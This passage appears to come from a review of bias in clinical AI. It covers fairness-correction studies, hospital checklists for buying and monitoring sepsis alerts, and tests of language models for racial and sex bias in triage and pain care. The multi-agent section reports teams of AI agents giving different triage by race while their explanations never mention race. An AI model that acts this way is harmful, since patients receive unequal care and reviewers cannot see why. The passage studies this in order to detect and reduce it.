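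Another weakness is that a reported improvement can depend on very few people. Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024), in *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, moved the decision thresholds of two neural networks and reported that this reduced racial bias in one of them by 41.62%. The test set had 6,579 people, but only 41 had the disorder. Only 17 Black people in the whole survey had it, so a test set made from a random fifth of the data would include three or four of them. Detecting one more would change the measured sensitivity for Black people by at least 25 percentage points, so the data are too sparse to justify reporting the reduction to two decimal places.

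Publication bias probably inflates the success rate too, as Gadhoumi and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers are less likely to write up failed techniques, and journals are less likely to publish them. Every study in the review that changed the data before training, or changed the training itself, reported success. Studies that compare techniques directly would help, but Cary and colleagues found only seven articles that did this for techniques to reduce racial and ethnic bias.

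The AHRQ review has similar limits. Only 7 of the 58 studies across its two main questions followed patients whose clinicians had used an algorithm to manage their care, or reported actual patient outcomes. The others estimated what would have happened.

### Trying every technique on the same patients

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested a dozen techniques on seven kinds of model, singly and in combination. It avoided selective reporting by averaging over all the results. It first used artificial datasets, each with the kind of bias that a particular technique is supposed to correct. The techniques generally worked on these datasets. On average, single techniques reduced the gap in error rates (equalised odds) by 0.0175, and combinations by 0.0331.

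The researchers then predicted strokes within two years in 11,160 real patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and compared four groups defined by race and sex. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single technique reduced the gap between groups, and on average the gap grew by 0.072. Combinations of techniques reduced it in 26.2% of runs, but the average increase was larger, at 0.163, and the models became less accurate.

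The best results came from reweighting a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and training it on balanced samples. This cut the gap from 0.063 to 0.014, while the AUC fell only from 0.824 to about 0.813. But the random forest had the smallest gap of the models to begin with.

These figures suggest how most published results could be successes even if the techniques usually fail. If each technique has a 22.3% chance of reducing the gap, and the results are independent, a team that tries 12 has a 95% chance that at least one will appear to work. If the team publishes only that result, readers will overestimate how often such techniques work. To guard against this, developers should choose the technique on one set of patients and test it on another.

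FairSelect covers only one clinical task, and some of its numbers are puzzling. One model's starting gap is 0.174 in one table but works out to 0.500 in another. The decision tree had a gap of 1.000, the largest possible, which is hard to believe in a test set with about 350 strokes unless one group was tiny. The individual results are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that techniques that work on purpose-built data often fail on real patient data.

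The techniques may also have failed because the models were tested on a different population. Souligne and colleagues developed the models on patients from six US states in 2018 and 2019 and tested them on patients from five other states in the next two years. Between the two groups, the share of Black patients rose from 9% to 28%, and the share who had a stroke rose from 7% to 15%. The researchers didn't report how the techniques performed on new patients from the original states, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of the change in population from weaknesses in the techniques.

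A correction that works at one hospital may well work poorly at another, because group-specific thresholds and recalibration depend on how scores and illness are distributed where the developer set them. If patients in one group arrive later and sicker at the new hospital, the old correction no longer fits. For example, the update to the kidney-injury model narrowed the gap between men and women in only one of the two health systems. A hospital should therefore repeat the subgroup tests on its own patients, even if the developer has already corrected the model.

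### When the gap closes because care gets worse

A gap between two groups can shrink because the model gets better for the worse-off group or because it gets worse for the other. The second is called levelling down. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of healthy patients in group A and 57% in group B, and a developer tries three ways to reduce the gap.

| | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged | Gap |
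|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 57% | 27 points |
| Version 1 | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| Version 2 | 43% | 44% | 1 point |
| Version 3 | 60% | 61% | 1 point |

Version 1 helps group B without harming group A, at least in false alarms. Version 2 helps group B but harms group A, and version 3 is worse for both. A developer who reported only the gap between the groups would make all three look equally successful.

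The study by Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues found real cases of this. It predicted which patients would drop out early, using records of 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction with medicines such as methadone. The original figures in the table are close to those of the study's best model for White and Black patients. That model was weak, with an AUC of 0.69, and it exaggerated a modest difference between the groups. About 60% of Black patients and 53% of White patients dropped out, but judging from the published error rates, the model flagged roughly 70% of Black patients and 44% of White patients. When a model can't clearly separate patients who will drop out from those who won't, many scores lie close to the cut-off, so a small shift in one group's scores can move many people across it.

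Reweighting reduced the gap in false positive rates from 27 points to about 3, exponentiated gradient reduction to about 4, and group-specific thresholds to about 1. However, the researchers report that thresholds often narrowed gaps by worsening both false positive rates and sensitivity for every group compared. In many cases, the other two techniques also raised error rates for at least one group.

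The results also varied between models. With a neural network, thresholds still left a racial gap of 20 points. Reweighting by age narrowed the gap between younger and older patients in two of the four models but widened it in the other two. But when the researchers divided patients by race and age together, or by race and ethnicity, the techniques generally narrowed the gaps in their best model and lowered the average false positive rate.

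Whether any of these changes would help patients depends on how a clinic treats the patients the model flags. If they get reminders, transport or counselling, a false alarm mostly wastes the clinic's time, and the serious error is to miss someone who will drop out. Among patients who dropped out, the original model missed about 44% of White patients and 21% of Black patients. If staff treat flagged patients as unreliable, false alarms do harm, and Black patients had far more of them. A correction that protects Black patients from stigma in one clinic could therefore take support away from them in another.

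Developers should report each group's false positive and false negative rates before and after any correction, since the gap between groups can narrow just because the model got worse for the group it served better. They should reject a version that makes every group worse off when a better one is available. Choosing between versions that help one group but harm another means judging which group's errors matter more, and patients and clinicians have at least as much right to make that judgement as the developer. Gadhoumi and colleagues found no study that had asked them how large a reduction in bias would be clinically meaningful.

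## What do they ask of hospitals that buy, deploy and monitor a tool?

Most hospitals buy their AI tools from outside suppliers, so the staff who use a tool rarely chose its label or trained its model. But the hospital decides which patients the tool scores, who sees the result and what they do about it. For example, many hospitals run software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

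A hospital that wants to buy such an alert could follow HEAAL, the checklists of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), or ABCDS Oversight (for "Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support"), the process that Duke University's health system applies to its own tools. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) describe Duke's process in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*. They were concerned that many hospitals start using models without a clear idea of their effects or a plan for detecting harm.

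All three take a tool through much the same stages.

| Stage | HEAAL, for a bought tool | Coalition for Health AI | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the tool | 15 procedures | Planning checklist | Model development, with tests on past records |
| Setting goals, testing locally and running a pilot | 13 procedures | 178 questions before the pilot | Silent evaluation, then effectiveness evaluation |
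| General launch | 3 procedures | 56 questions after the pilot | General deployment |
| Monitoring, updating and withdrawal | 6 procedures | 60 questions, repeated at intervals | Regular monitoring |

### Choosing the alert

Under HEAAL, senior leaders, managers, clinicians and patients first agree on the problem and list the groups who may already get worse care. For sepsis, the list might include patients who can't describe their symptoms because they don't share a language with the staff. The team then works through 13 procedures before it picks a product. Data scientists check the model's training data for a bad label, unequal measurement and missing groups. They also look for hidden stratification, where a broad category hides a type of patient the model works badly for, such as people with sepsis but no fever.

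Kim and colleagues put most of these checks early for a bought tool, so the hospital can find a bad label before it signs a contract, and later for a model the hospital builds itself. But the checks require the vendor's training data, which the vendor may not want to share. *Addressing the "elephant in the room" of AI clinical decision support through organisation-level regulation* (2022) warned that suppliers of record systems can't just assure hospitals that their private procedures are sound. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (2026) offers sample contract clauses and an equity audit to complete before buying. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys, so it should ask then for results in each group and for the right to run its own tests.

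The Coalition for Health AI suggests that the vendor appoint its own Reporters to gather evidence alongside the hospital's. The hospital can then compare several vendors' answers, or pilot two products before choosing. One of the 178 questions is whether every input will be available when the model needs it. A model trained on past records may rely on diagnoses that staff enter only after a patient goes home. Another question is whether a simpler alternative, such as a fixed rule, would work as well.

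The hospital also rates the clinical risk on a four-level scale, and a licensed clinician should do the rating. Because sepsis is a critical condition, an alert that only informs care is level II, and one that drives care is level III.

A "yes" on the coalition's form can be a good or a bad sign. It is good when the question is whether the team has tested the model on local patients, but bad when the question is whether using a proxy could exclude disadvantaged groups. Counting the yeses would therefore be pointless, and the coalition says the form is not a pass-or-fail test. The Reviewer has to weigh the evidence and decide whether the project goes ahead.

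Under HEAAL, the hospital next sets equity objectives, such as giving antibiotics to patients with limited English as quickly as to everyone else. Senior leaders, managers and clinicians choose the objectives and the fairness metrics. This is the only one of HEAAL's eight decision points that does not list patients as participants. The omission is strange because the choice of metric determines which patients count most when the tool's errors are weighed.

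### Why test the alert on local patients?

A model can work well in the hospital where its developers trained it but badly in another, which may have older patients, order fewer blood tests or record infections differently. Some inputs also depend on what doctors do. If a model uses antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, it may alert staff only after a doctor has suspected the disease. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in one group of patients, the alert will then also come later for that group.

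The best-known failure involved an early version of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that routine use had not revealed the problem. This is understandable, since nurses notice false alarms but seldom learn that the model missed a case.

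Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't apply to the current version, but they are still a good reason to test locally. A failure in a single group would be even harder to notice, because most staff would see the alert work normally for most patients.

HEAAL and the coalition recommend that the hospital test the model on each relevant group of local patients. Data scientists usually begin with past records, which is quick and can't affect anyone's care. If the model does badly, the hospital can restrict its use, choose another product or ask the vendor to recalibrate it.

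### Running the alert silently

In a silent evaluation, the model scores patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the scores. This reveals problems that don't show up in past records, such as blood results that reach the model too late to be useful. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system that silently ran 12 models at Stanford Health Care to predict laboratory results. The paper argues that hospitals need this step because a model may perform differently on live data.

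*Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system to optimize COVID-19 hospital admission decisions* (2022) describes a tool launched after a silent period, when clinicians could not see its output. Five emergency departments began running the tool silently on 25 November 2020 to estimate how likely COVID-19 patients were to deteriorate. The first department let its clinicians see the tool on 8 December and the last on 23 February 2021. The project team tracked admissions, intensive care, deaths within 24 hours, and returns within 72 hours by patients sent home, and reported the silent and visible periods separately.

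The silent period therefore lasted 13 days in the first department and 90 in the last. Thirteen days may be enough to find a broken data feed, but it is too short to judge how well the tool works for a small group of patients. If a group had one sepsis case a week, a hospital would see about two cases in 13 days and about 13 in 90 days. The hospital could extend the silent period, or it could record the uncertainty, launch the tool and keep checking how it performs for that group.

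### Showing it to a few clinicians

Duke calls the next phase "effectiveness evaluation". In this phase, a small set of users sees the tool, and the hospital compares the tool's performance and uptake with an existing standard. Duke's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists the evidence that reviewers may want before clinical use. This evidence includes a training plan, screenshots of what staff will see, a fact sheet about the model, and a record of changes to its inputs or alert threshold. Reviewers may also require approval from a research ethics board.

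A vice dean for data science and a chief quality officer co-chair Duke's oversight committee. According to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, its members include the chairs of subcommittees on regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring, along with leaders from nursing and innovation. Duke has also written a guide that standardises the review criteria. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* explains that the guide is meant to make local oversight objective. Without shared criteria, a tool's approval could depend on who reviewed it.

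CHAI (2024) asks, in its checklist for the end of the pilot, whether the pilot patients represented everyone the tool will eventually score. A sepsis alert that worked in a well-staffed intensive care unit might fail on a general ward at night. CHAI also asks whether the tool is better than usual care, and whether the hospital has measured clinical outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. HEAAL similarly requires hospitals to run a pilot and compare the results with their equity objectives.

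CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis models suggests a risk ratio, the rate of an outcome with the tool divided by the rate without it. If 30 of 1,000 patients died with the alert and 40 of 1,000 without it, the ratio would be 0.75. This is closer to what patients care about than an AUC, but it is only informative if the two sets of patients were otherwise similar. The framework also lists the SOFA score, which works less well in some groups, so a hospital that relies on it to judge its alert could miss a problem in those groups.

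### When staff respond differently to the same alert

An accurate alert can widen the gap in care between two groups if staff act on it more often for one of them. In this invented example, each group has 100 patients with sepsis. Before the alert, staff treat 40 patients early in group A and 30 in group B. The alert then detects 80 cases in each group, but staff respond promptly to 90% of the alerts in group A and 50% in group B. If nobody else gets early treatment, 72 patients in group A and 40 in group B now do. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 10 patients to 32, even though the model's sensitivity is 80% in both.

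Prejudice may explain such a difference, but so may staffing. Kim and colleagues point out that places caring for disadvantaged patients may have fewer staff to follow up on a model's output. Adding nurses there could do more good than any change to the model.

Under CHAI's end-of-pilot checklist, hospitals check whether they can tell if differences in users' behaviour affect the treatment of particular groups. To find out, a hospital needs to record each alert, the patient's group, whether anyone acted and how soon. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) recommends comparing clinicians' override rates by specialty, ward, seniority and role. If senior doctors dismiss most alerts and junior doctors accept most of them, the juniors may need training, or the alert may not be specific enough. But comparing clinicians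 doesn't show whether they treat patients unequally, so the hospital also has to compare patient groups.

Raw override rates can mislead. If the alert gives more false alarms in group B, clinicians are right to dismiss more alerts there. It is fairer to take only the patients who turned out to have sepsis and compare how quickly staff treated each group after the alert. Obermeyer and colleagues found no clear sign that doctors responded unequally to equal scores, but they studied enrolment in a care programme, so their finding is weak evidence about how a busy nurse will respond to an alarm at night.

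Clinicians can also trust a tool too much. Sánchez reviewed experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, incorrect advice misled even doctors with training in AI. If a sepsis alert misses more cases in one group and nurses are reassured when no alert appears, patients in that group could do worse than they would without the tool. CHAI sensibly wants the training material to warn about over-reliance, but a warning alone may not prevent it.

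### What to monitor after the launch

After full launch, CHAI (2024) asks hospitals to watch for drift in the model's inputs, outputs and outcomes, both overall and in each relevant group. HEAAL also covers changes in the working environment and in health inequities. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might track the share of patients in each group with no recent blood test (an input), the number of alerts per 100 patients (an output), and how soon staff gave antibiotics and how many patients died (outcomes).

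CHAI asks hospitals to choose and justify the intervals and limits themselves, and to set up automatic warnings for the people responsible. Hospitals can check inputs and alert rates every day because they don't have to wait for patient outcomes. Sensitivity takes longer to assess. A group with 60 sepsis cases a year has about five a month, so the alert might detect four of them one month and two the next by chance. Monthly figures for that group would trigger needless warnings, so a hospital would do better to look at the past 12 months at each check.

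Poor data can hide problems in the groups that most need monitoring. If staff often don't record patients' language, the hospital can't reliably compare patients by language. One of the coalition's 60 questions is whether such gaps affect monitoring more in some groups than in others.

*AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed limits to decide whether an updated model is approved, conditionally approved, sent for clinical review or rejected. The system signals drift when a statistical test shows that current data differ from earlier data by more than a set limit. It also has a minimum standard of performance and a fixed reference from the past. In a test on sepsis data, one update was conditionally approved because of differences between sites, and the next was sent for clinical review because it fell below the fixed reference.

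Using the original version as a fixed reference guards against slow decline. If sensitivity falls by one percentage point with each of ten updates, every change looks trivial next to the previous version, but comparison with the original shows a loss of ten points. *AEGIS* contrasts this approach with Duke's, which relies on periodic review by people. A hospital could sensibly use both, with automatic limits that trigger a review and a committee that decides what to do. It would need to apply the limits to each patient group separately, since the average can stay steady while one group's results get worse.

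Hospitals should also evaluate a tool again whenever anyone changes its model, inputs or threshold, according to *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (2026), a review of steroid treatment for sepsis. A hospital that buys its tool therefore needs the vendor to announce updates in advance.

### When treatment hides the outcome

Once staff act on an alert, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose a model correctly predicts that, without early treatment, 40 of every 100 flagged patients will go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Early treatment halves this risk, and staff give it to more of the flagged patients in group A than in group B.

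| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cases of shock without early treatment | 40 | 40 |
| Treated early | 90 | 50 |
| Shock despite early treatment | 18 | 10 |
| Shock without early treatment | 4 | 20 |
| All cases of shock | 22 | 30 |

The model is right, and the problem is that fewer patients in group B get treated. But in a monitoring report, the model would appear to overestimate risk in both groups, and more so in group A. If the hospital recalibrated the scores to match these results, they would drop from 40% to 22% in group A and to 30% in group B. With an alert threshold of 25%, staff would then stop getting alerts for patients in group A, who were doing well because of the alerts.

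An alert can also look more accurate than it is. It may prompt doctors to order tests that lead them to diagnose sepsis in flagged patients, while similar cases among other patients go unrecorded.

None of the coalition's 60 questions about monitoring mentions either problem. The silent period helps with both, because it shows how well the model predicted outcomes before anyone acted on its scores, but that evidence gets out of date. Launching in one department at a time lets the hospital compare departments that have the tool with those still waiting. Withholding some alerts at random would give the clearest answer, but it is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alert saves lives. At a minimum, the hospital should look at treatment rates alongside the model's accuracy before it recalibrates the model.

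### Turning the alert off

Before the pilot begins, the coalition asks whether there is a plan for withdrawing the tool and whether users understand it. It later asks who decides whether to repair or withdraw the tool after a safety problem, and what happens if the vendor stops supporting it. HEAAL has three procedures for deciding whether to update a tool, stop using it or extend it to a new setting. *A testable framework* treats a steady rise in alerts without a matching rise in clinical action as a reason to consider withdrawal.

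Switching off a tool also has risks. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may explain the fall. A hospital that withdraws a sepsis alert should tell staff how to screen patients without it. It should do the same if it turns off the alert only for a group in which the alert works badly, since those patients would otherwise have no systematic screening.

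### Who can afford all this?

The coalition's three checklists contain 294 questions, excluding the planning stage. If each question took half an hour, answering them all for one tool would take 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks, not counting repeats of the monitoring questions. A hospital with ten tools would need one person working full time for most of a year.

HEAAL has fewer steps, but some of them are large projects. A project manager at Duke who tried it on a model for sepsis in children found it "quite a bit of work" but reasonable, and particularly helpful for understanding gaps in algorithms. Kim and colleagues report this feedback but not how well the model performed in different groups of children. The trial therefore shows that a well-equipped team can complete the procedures, but not whether the procedures detect bias. Teams in New York and Dallas planned to apply HEAAL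 to models for postpartum depression and for sorting patients into groups with similar needs, and to publish their findings.

Kim and colleagues want each hospital to repeat the HEAAL assessment, even for a product that others have already checked, because patients, staff and data differ between hospitals. They acknowledge that hospitals can't apply all of HEAAL to every tool without significant support. They also warn that hospitals worried about discrimination may avoid AI altogether, including tools that would improve care. Their proposals include help from national bodies and higher payments for products that have passed a rigorous assessment.

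Small hospitals have fewer specialists and fewer patients whose data can show whether a tool works. Safety-net hospitals, which treat many uninsured and poor patients, often have little money to spare, even though their patients are among those the checklists are meant to protect. The coalition suggests that small clinics hire outside experts or look for vendors who already follow good practice or are open about their methods. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems and says which leaders should make which decisions.

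A vendor's label and training data need examining only once, so hospitals could share that work. They could also pool their results to get enough patients in each group. Each hospital would still have to check that the alert receives the right data and that someone is available to respond. Even without a data scientist, a hospital could record how long staff take to act on alerts for different groups of patients.

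## Do the checklists fit language models and teams of AI agents?

Hospitals have begun trying large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and write a reply to whatever the user types. A single language model can summarise a patient's notes, draft a letter or suggest how urgently someone needs care, whereas a sepsis alert estimates only one risk. Most checklists were written for tools like the sepsis alert, and several of their items are hard to answer for a language model.

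| Checklist item | Difficulty with a language model | What a hospital can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the training data | The developer usually doesn't disclose the data | Test the model's answers on local cases |
| Whether the label is a poor stand-in | There is no single clinical label | Define a good answer for each task, and check that definition for bias |
| Error rates at the chosen threshold | The output is free text, with no risk score | Restrict the model to fixed answers, or have clinicians grade the text |
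| Testing on data not used in training | The model may have seen public test cases | Use unpublished local records |
| Results for the version in use | The vendor can change the model at any time | Fix the version by contract if possible, and repeat the tests |

The items about framing still work, because a hospital can ask what staff will do with an answer whatever kind of software produced it.

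Free text takes a long time to check. In *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that automatic scores based on shared words often agree poorly with human judgement. Such a score can rate "not correct" as a close match for "correct". They recommend that several clinicians grade the text, where possible without knowing its source. If each summary took five minutes, one clinician would need about 167 hours to grade 1,000 summaries in each of two groups.

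Fixed answers are easier to count, but the labels used to check them can be biased. A hospital could ask the model for a triage level, which says how urgently a patient needs care, and compare it with the level a nurse recorded. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an analysis of matched cases in which African American patients got less urgent levels than White patients and waited longer. A model that agreed perfectly with those nurses would also give African American patients less urgent levels.

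### Changing only the patient's description

Researchers therefore often test a model by changing only the description of the patient. They make copies of one case that differ in a single phrase, such as "a White man" or "a Black man", submit each copy separately, and compare the answers. The test doesn't require the training data or even a known right answer, so a hospital can run it on a product it has bought.

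Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a difference between two answers may not be due to the description. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this with an AI agent, a language model set up to carry out several steps in a row. The agent handled triage, tests, admission and prescribing for 16 invented patients, ten times each, with nothing changed between runs. Pairs of runs disagreed on 8.7% of yes/no decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

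Many studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when the patient's description changes. Comparing this rate with how often the model's answers differ on an identical description can hide a serious bias. Suppose a model recommends intensive care in 20% of runs when a patient is White and in 10% when the same patient is Black. Two runs of the White version will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), while a White run and a Black run will disagree 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). The flip rate is lower than the inconsistency between runs of the White version, even though the model recommends intensive care half as often for the Black patient.

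Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this happens. The expected flip rate is the average rate at which each version disagrees with itself, plus the square of the difference in probability between the two versions. Here the average is 25% and the squared difference is 0.1², or one percentage point, so even a large bias barely changes the total. Counting which patient each flip favours detects the bias much better. In this example, 18 of every 26 disagreements favour the White patient and 8 favour the Black patient.

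### When the answer should change

Identical answers can also be wrong. A young woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, and a patient who sleeps on the street can't follow advice to rest at home. A model that didn't account for these facts would pass a test for identical answers but give worse advice.

The usual solution is to leave such cases out. Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related visits and did not swap the gender in 22 other cases linked to the patient's sex. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead list in advance which differences would be clinically defensible for each characteristic and decision. Their approach is better for a hospital, because the hospital still has to use the model on the patients a study would exclude.

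*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a second test, in which a model had to make a small clinical change to an exam question so that a different answer became correct. The most accurate of the six models tested answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but succeeded at the second test only 63.3% of the time. When the models were just answering questions, adding a description of the patient changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers across the six models, though some of those changes may have been random.

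The wording of the test matters too. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared each case with a copy that added a phrase about something like housing or insurance. If the answer changes, the cause could be the meaning of the phrase or just the extra text. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by putting a line of matching length in every version.

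A name can suggest a patient's group less obviously than a label, but a particular name may have its own effect. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used two names for each group. On a scale of 0 to 10, one model, gemma3, rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but the difference was only 0.01 when the White man was called Todd Walsh. A study that used only "Greg Baker" could have mistaken the effect of that name for a racial difference.

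Real patients differ in more than a phrase or a name. They describe their symptoms differently, and their records may contain fewer tests or a doctor's disparaging remark. A model could treat every relabelled copy alike and still do badly for patients whose records contain little information, so a hospital also needs to compare the model's performance on real patients from each group.

### What the experiments found

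The largest of these experiments was by Omar and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*). According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained after correction for multiple testing, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

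Later tests had more varied results. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 cases based on real emergency visits in Boston. The triage level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Nemotron-3-Super changed the level most often, but almost equally in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent level about twice as often as the male version. Ranking the models by how often the level changed would therefore have wrongly identified Nemotron-3-Super as the most unfair to women.

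Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs but in only 0.4% of repeat runs, so most of its flips were not random. Hiding the patient's name, gender and age cut the flip rate to 0.5% and made the model's triage agree slightly less with the recorded levels. For DeepSeek, hiding all three removed the imbalance between women and men, but part of it came back when the researchers left in age, which a triage tool can hardly do without. Asking the models to reason step by step made their triage less accurate in all five cases and raised the flip rate in four.

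The study of pain by Young and Matthews found much less bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, on 50 cases written by a clinician and six they wrote themselves, and either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, average pain ratings for any group differed from those for White men by at most 0.17 points out of 10. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients, whereas human doctors tend to undertreat Black patients' pain.

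The results for opioids are less reassuring. On the six cases, the researchers couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the clinician's cases, 9 of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to White men at least 95% of the time, which leaves little room for a gap. In a pilot, two models copied the patient's own pain score whenever the case included it, so the test could not have detected bias in those models' ratings.

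The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. With the same cases and a White male patient, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Some of this variation may come from differences in software and prompts, but a hospital that changes its model could still change its patients' treatment substantially. The commercial models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not their makers' strongest, so the findings may not apply to newer or larger ones.

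Results for one task may not carry over to another either. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that the kind and extent of bias varied with the task and the model.

### Teams of agents

Some developers have several agents discuss a case before answering, in the hope that discussion will correct individual mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion also corrects bias. Each team consisted of five copies of one of five open models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama). The teams assessed 120 emergency cases from Boston, in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading other agents' answers. A final step combined the five answers into one decision.

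The teams were arranged in four ways. In the first three, each agent read the answers of all four others, of its two neighbours in a ring, or of only the previous agent in a chain. In the fourth, a central agent read everyone's answers and the others read only the central agent's.

In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team gave Black patients more urgent triage than White patients on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 levels on a five-level scale. The gap was in this direction in 57 of the 60 runs, and the other three had no gap. When the Qwen3 agents all read one another's answers, for example, the team chose a more urgent level for the Black version in 23 of 360 comparisons, for the White version in 6, and the same level for both in the other 331.

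One case shows how discussion can fail to help. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure. When he was described as White, all five agents rated him level 3. When he was described as Black, three rated him level 2, which is more urgent, and two rated him level 3. Those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion, so the final decision on each version was unanimous, but the ratings still differed by race.

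The paper calls this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable on its own. The models also passed a check of average accuracy. In the 60 cases with a triage level recorded at the hospital, the teams' average errors for Black and White versions differed by less than 0.05 levels. But their average error was between 0.7 and 1.0 levels, so this check could hardly have revealed such a small gap. The models also tended to underestimate urgency, so rating Black patients as more urgent often brought the answer slightly closer to the recorded level.

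Wang, Wang and Yang warn that auditing each model separately can't establish that a team is safe. This is good advice, but their results on race don't demonstrate it. The changed-description test had already found the gap in the individual models, where swapping the patient's race changed 6.2% to 10.6% of triage levels, mostly to give the Black version more urgent care. The evidence for a hidden bias comes from a smaller experiment on patient sex, which used one model. After the first round of discussion in the centralised team, recommendations for scans shifted in ten cases, each time in favour of men. The team's final decisions showed no sex gap, so it isn't clear that any patient would have been worse off.

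The paper also reports that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies its bias. That is doubtful, because the gap varied almost as much before the agents had read one another's answers, when the arrangement could not yet have made any difference. At that stage, Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086.

The researchers tried to reduce the gap by telling the final step to be fair or by hiding race from it, but neither changed the gap by more than about 0.02, because the agents' answers already contained the difference. Telling every agent to set stereotypes aside made the gap larger in 17 of 20 combinations. Reading the agents' explanations wouldn't have exposed the problem. In a rerun with two of the models, the researchers collected 1,983 explanations from cases where the two versions got different triage levels, and none mentioned race.

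Wang, Wang and Yang's preferred solution gives each agent a different version of the patient's record, including one with no stated race. When all the agents read one another's answers, the gap fell by 67% to 94%. However, this compares agents in the new team with the old team's final decisions. Removing race from every agent's input is simpler and closed the gap completely, with almost no change in accuracy. Their method might help when other details in the record reveal a patient's race, but the study didn't test that.

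### Checklists written for generative AI

MI-CLAIM-GEN, a reporting guideline by Miao and colleagues for studies of generative AI, updates a 2020 guideline for prediction models. Researchers who follow it list every model and outside tool in the system, describe how they kept test data separate, and share the prompts they tried. These items address several of the problems in the table above.

The guideline is much weaker on fairness. Its one item on bias also covers privacy, security and other harms, and authors answer it by ticking "discussion", "identification" or "mitigation", so a paragraph of discussion is enough. The accompanying text strongly encourages authors to compare performance across patient groups "when possible", but no item requires it. The text also mentions comparing a model's answers when inputs are nearly identical, but to explain the model's behaviour rather than to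 test for bias.

Authors also complete a model card, a one-page summary of what the model is for and where it may fail. The example card, for an invented sepsis model, warns of possible underdiagnosis in underrepresented racial and ethnic groups but gives no figures for any group. It recommends that an expert review 50 random outputs a week, which would include about two or three from a group that makes up 5% of patients.

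TRIPOD-LLM adapts TRIPOD+AI to language models. The review *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used it to judge the reporting of studies on kidney disease and found that few addressed fairness, bias or practical use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023) offers a third list, TREGAI, which links ethical principles to possible actions. All three are for reporting research, and a hospital can't learn from a published study how its own combination of model version, prompt and agents will behave.

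The hospital therefore has to test the complete system itself, with several names or descriptions per group and repeated runs, after deciding which answers should differ and how large a gap it will accept. The computing can be cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for more than 37,000 answers in their study of pain, although stronger models and longer cases would cost more. Most of the expense is likely to be clinicians' time, because they have to judge whether each difference is justified.

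## Does anyone have to follow these recommendations, and do they?

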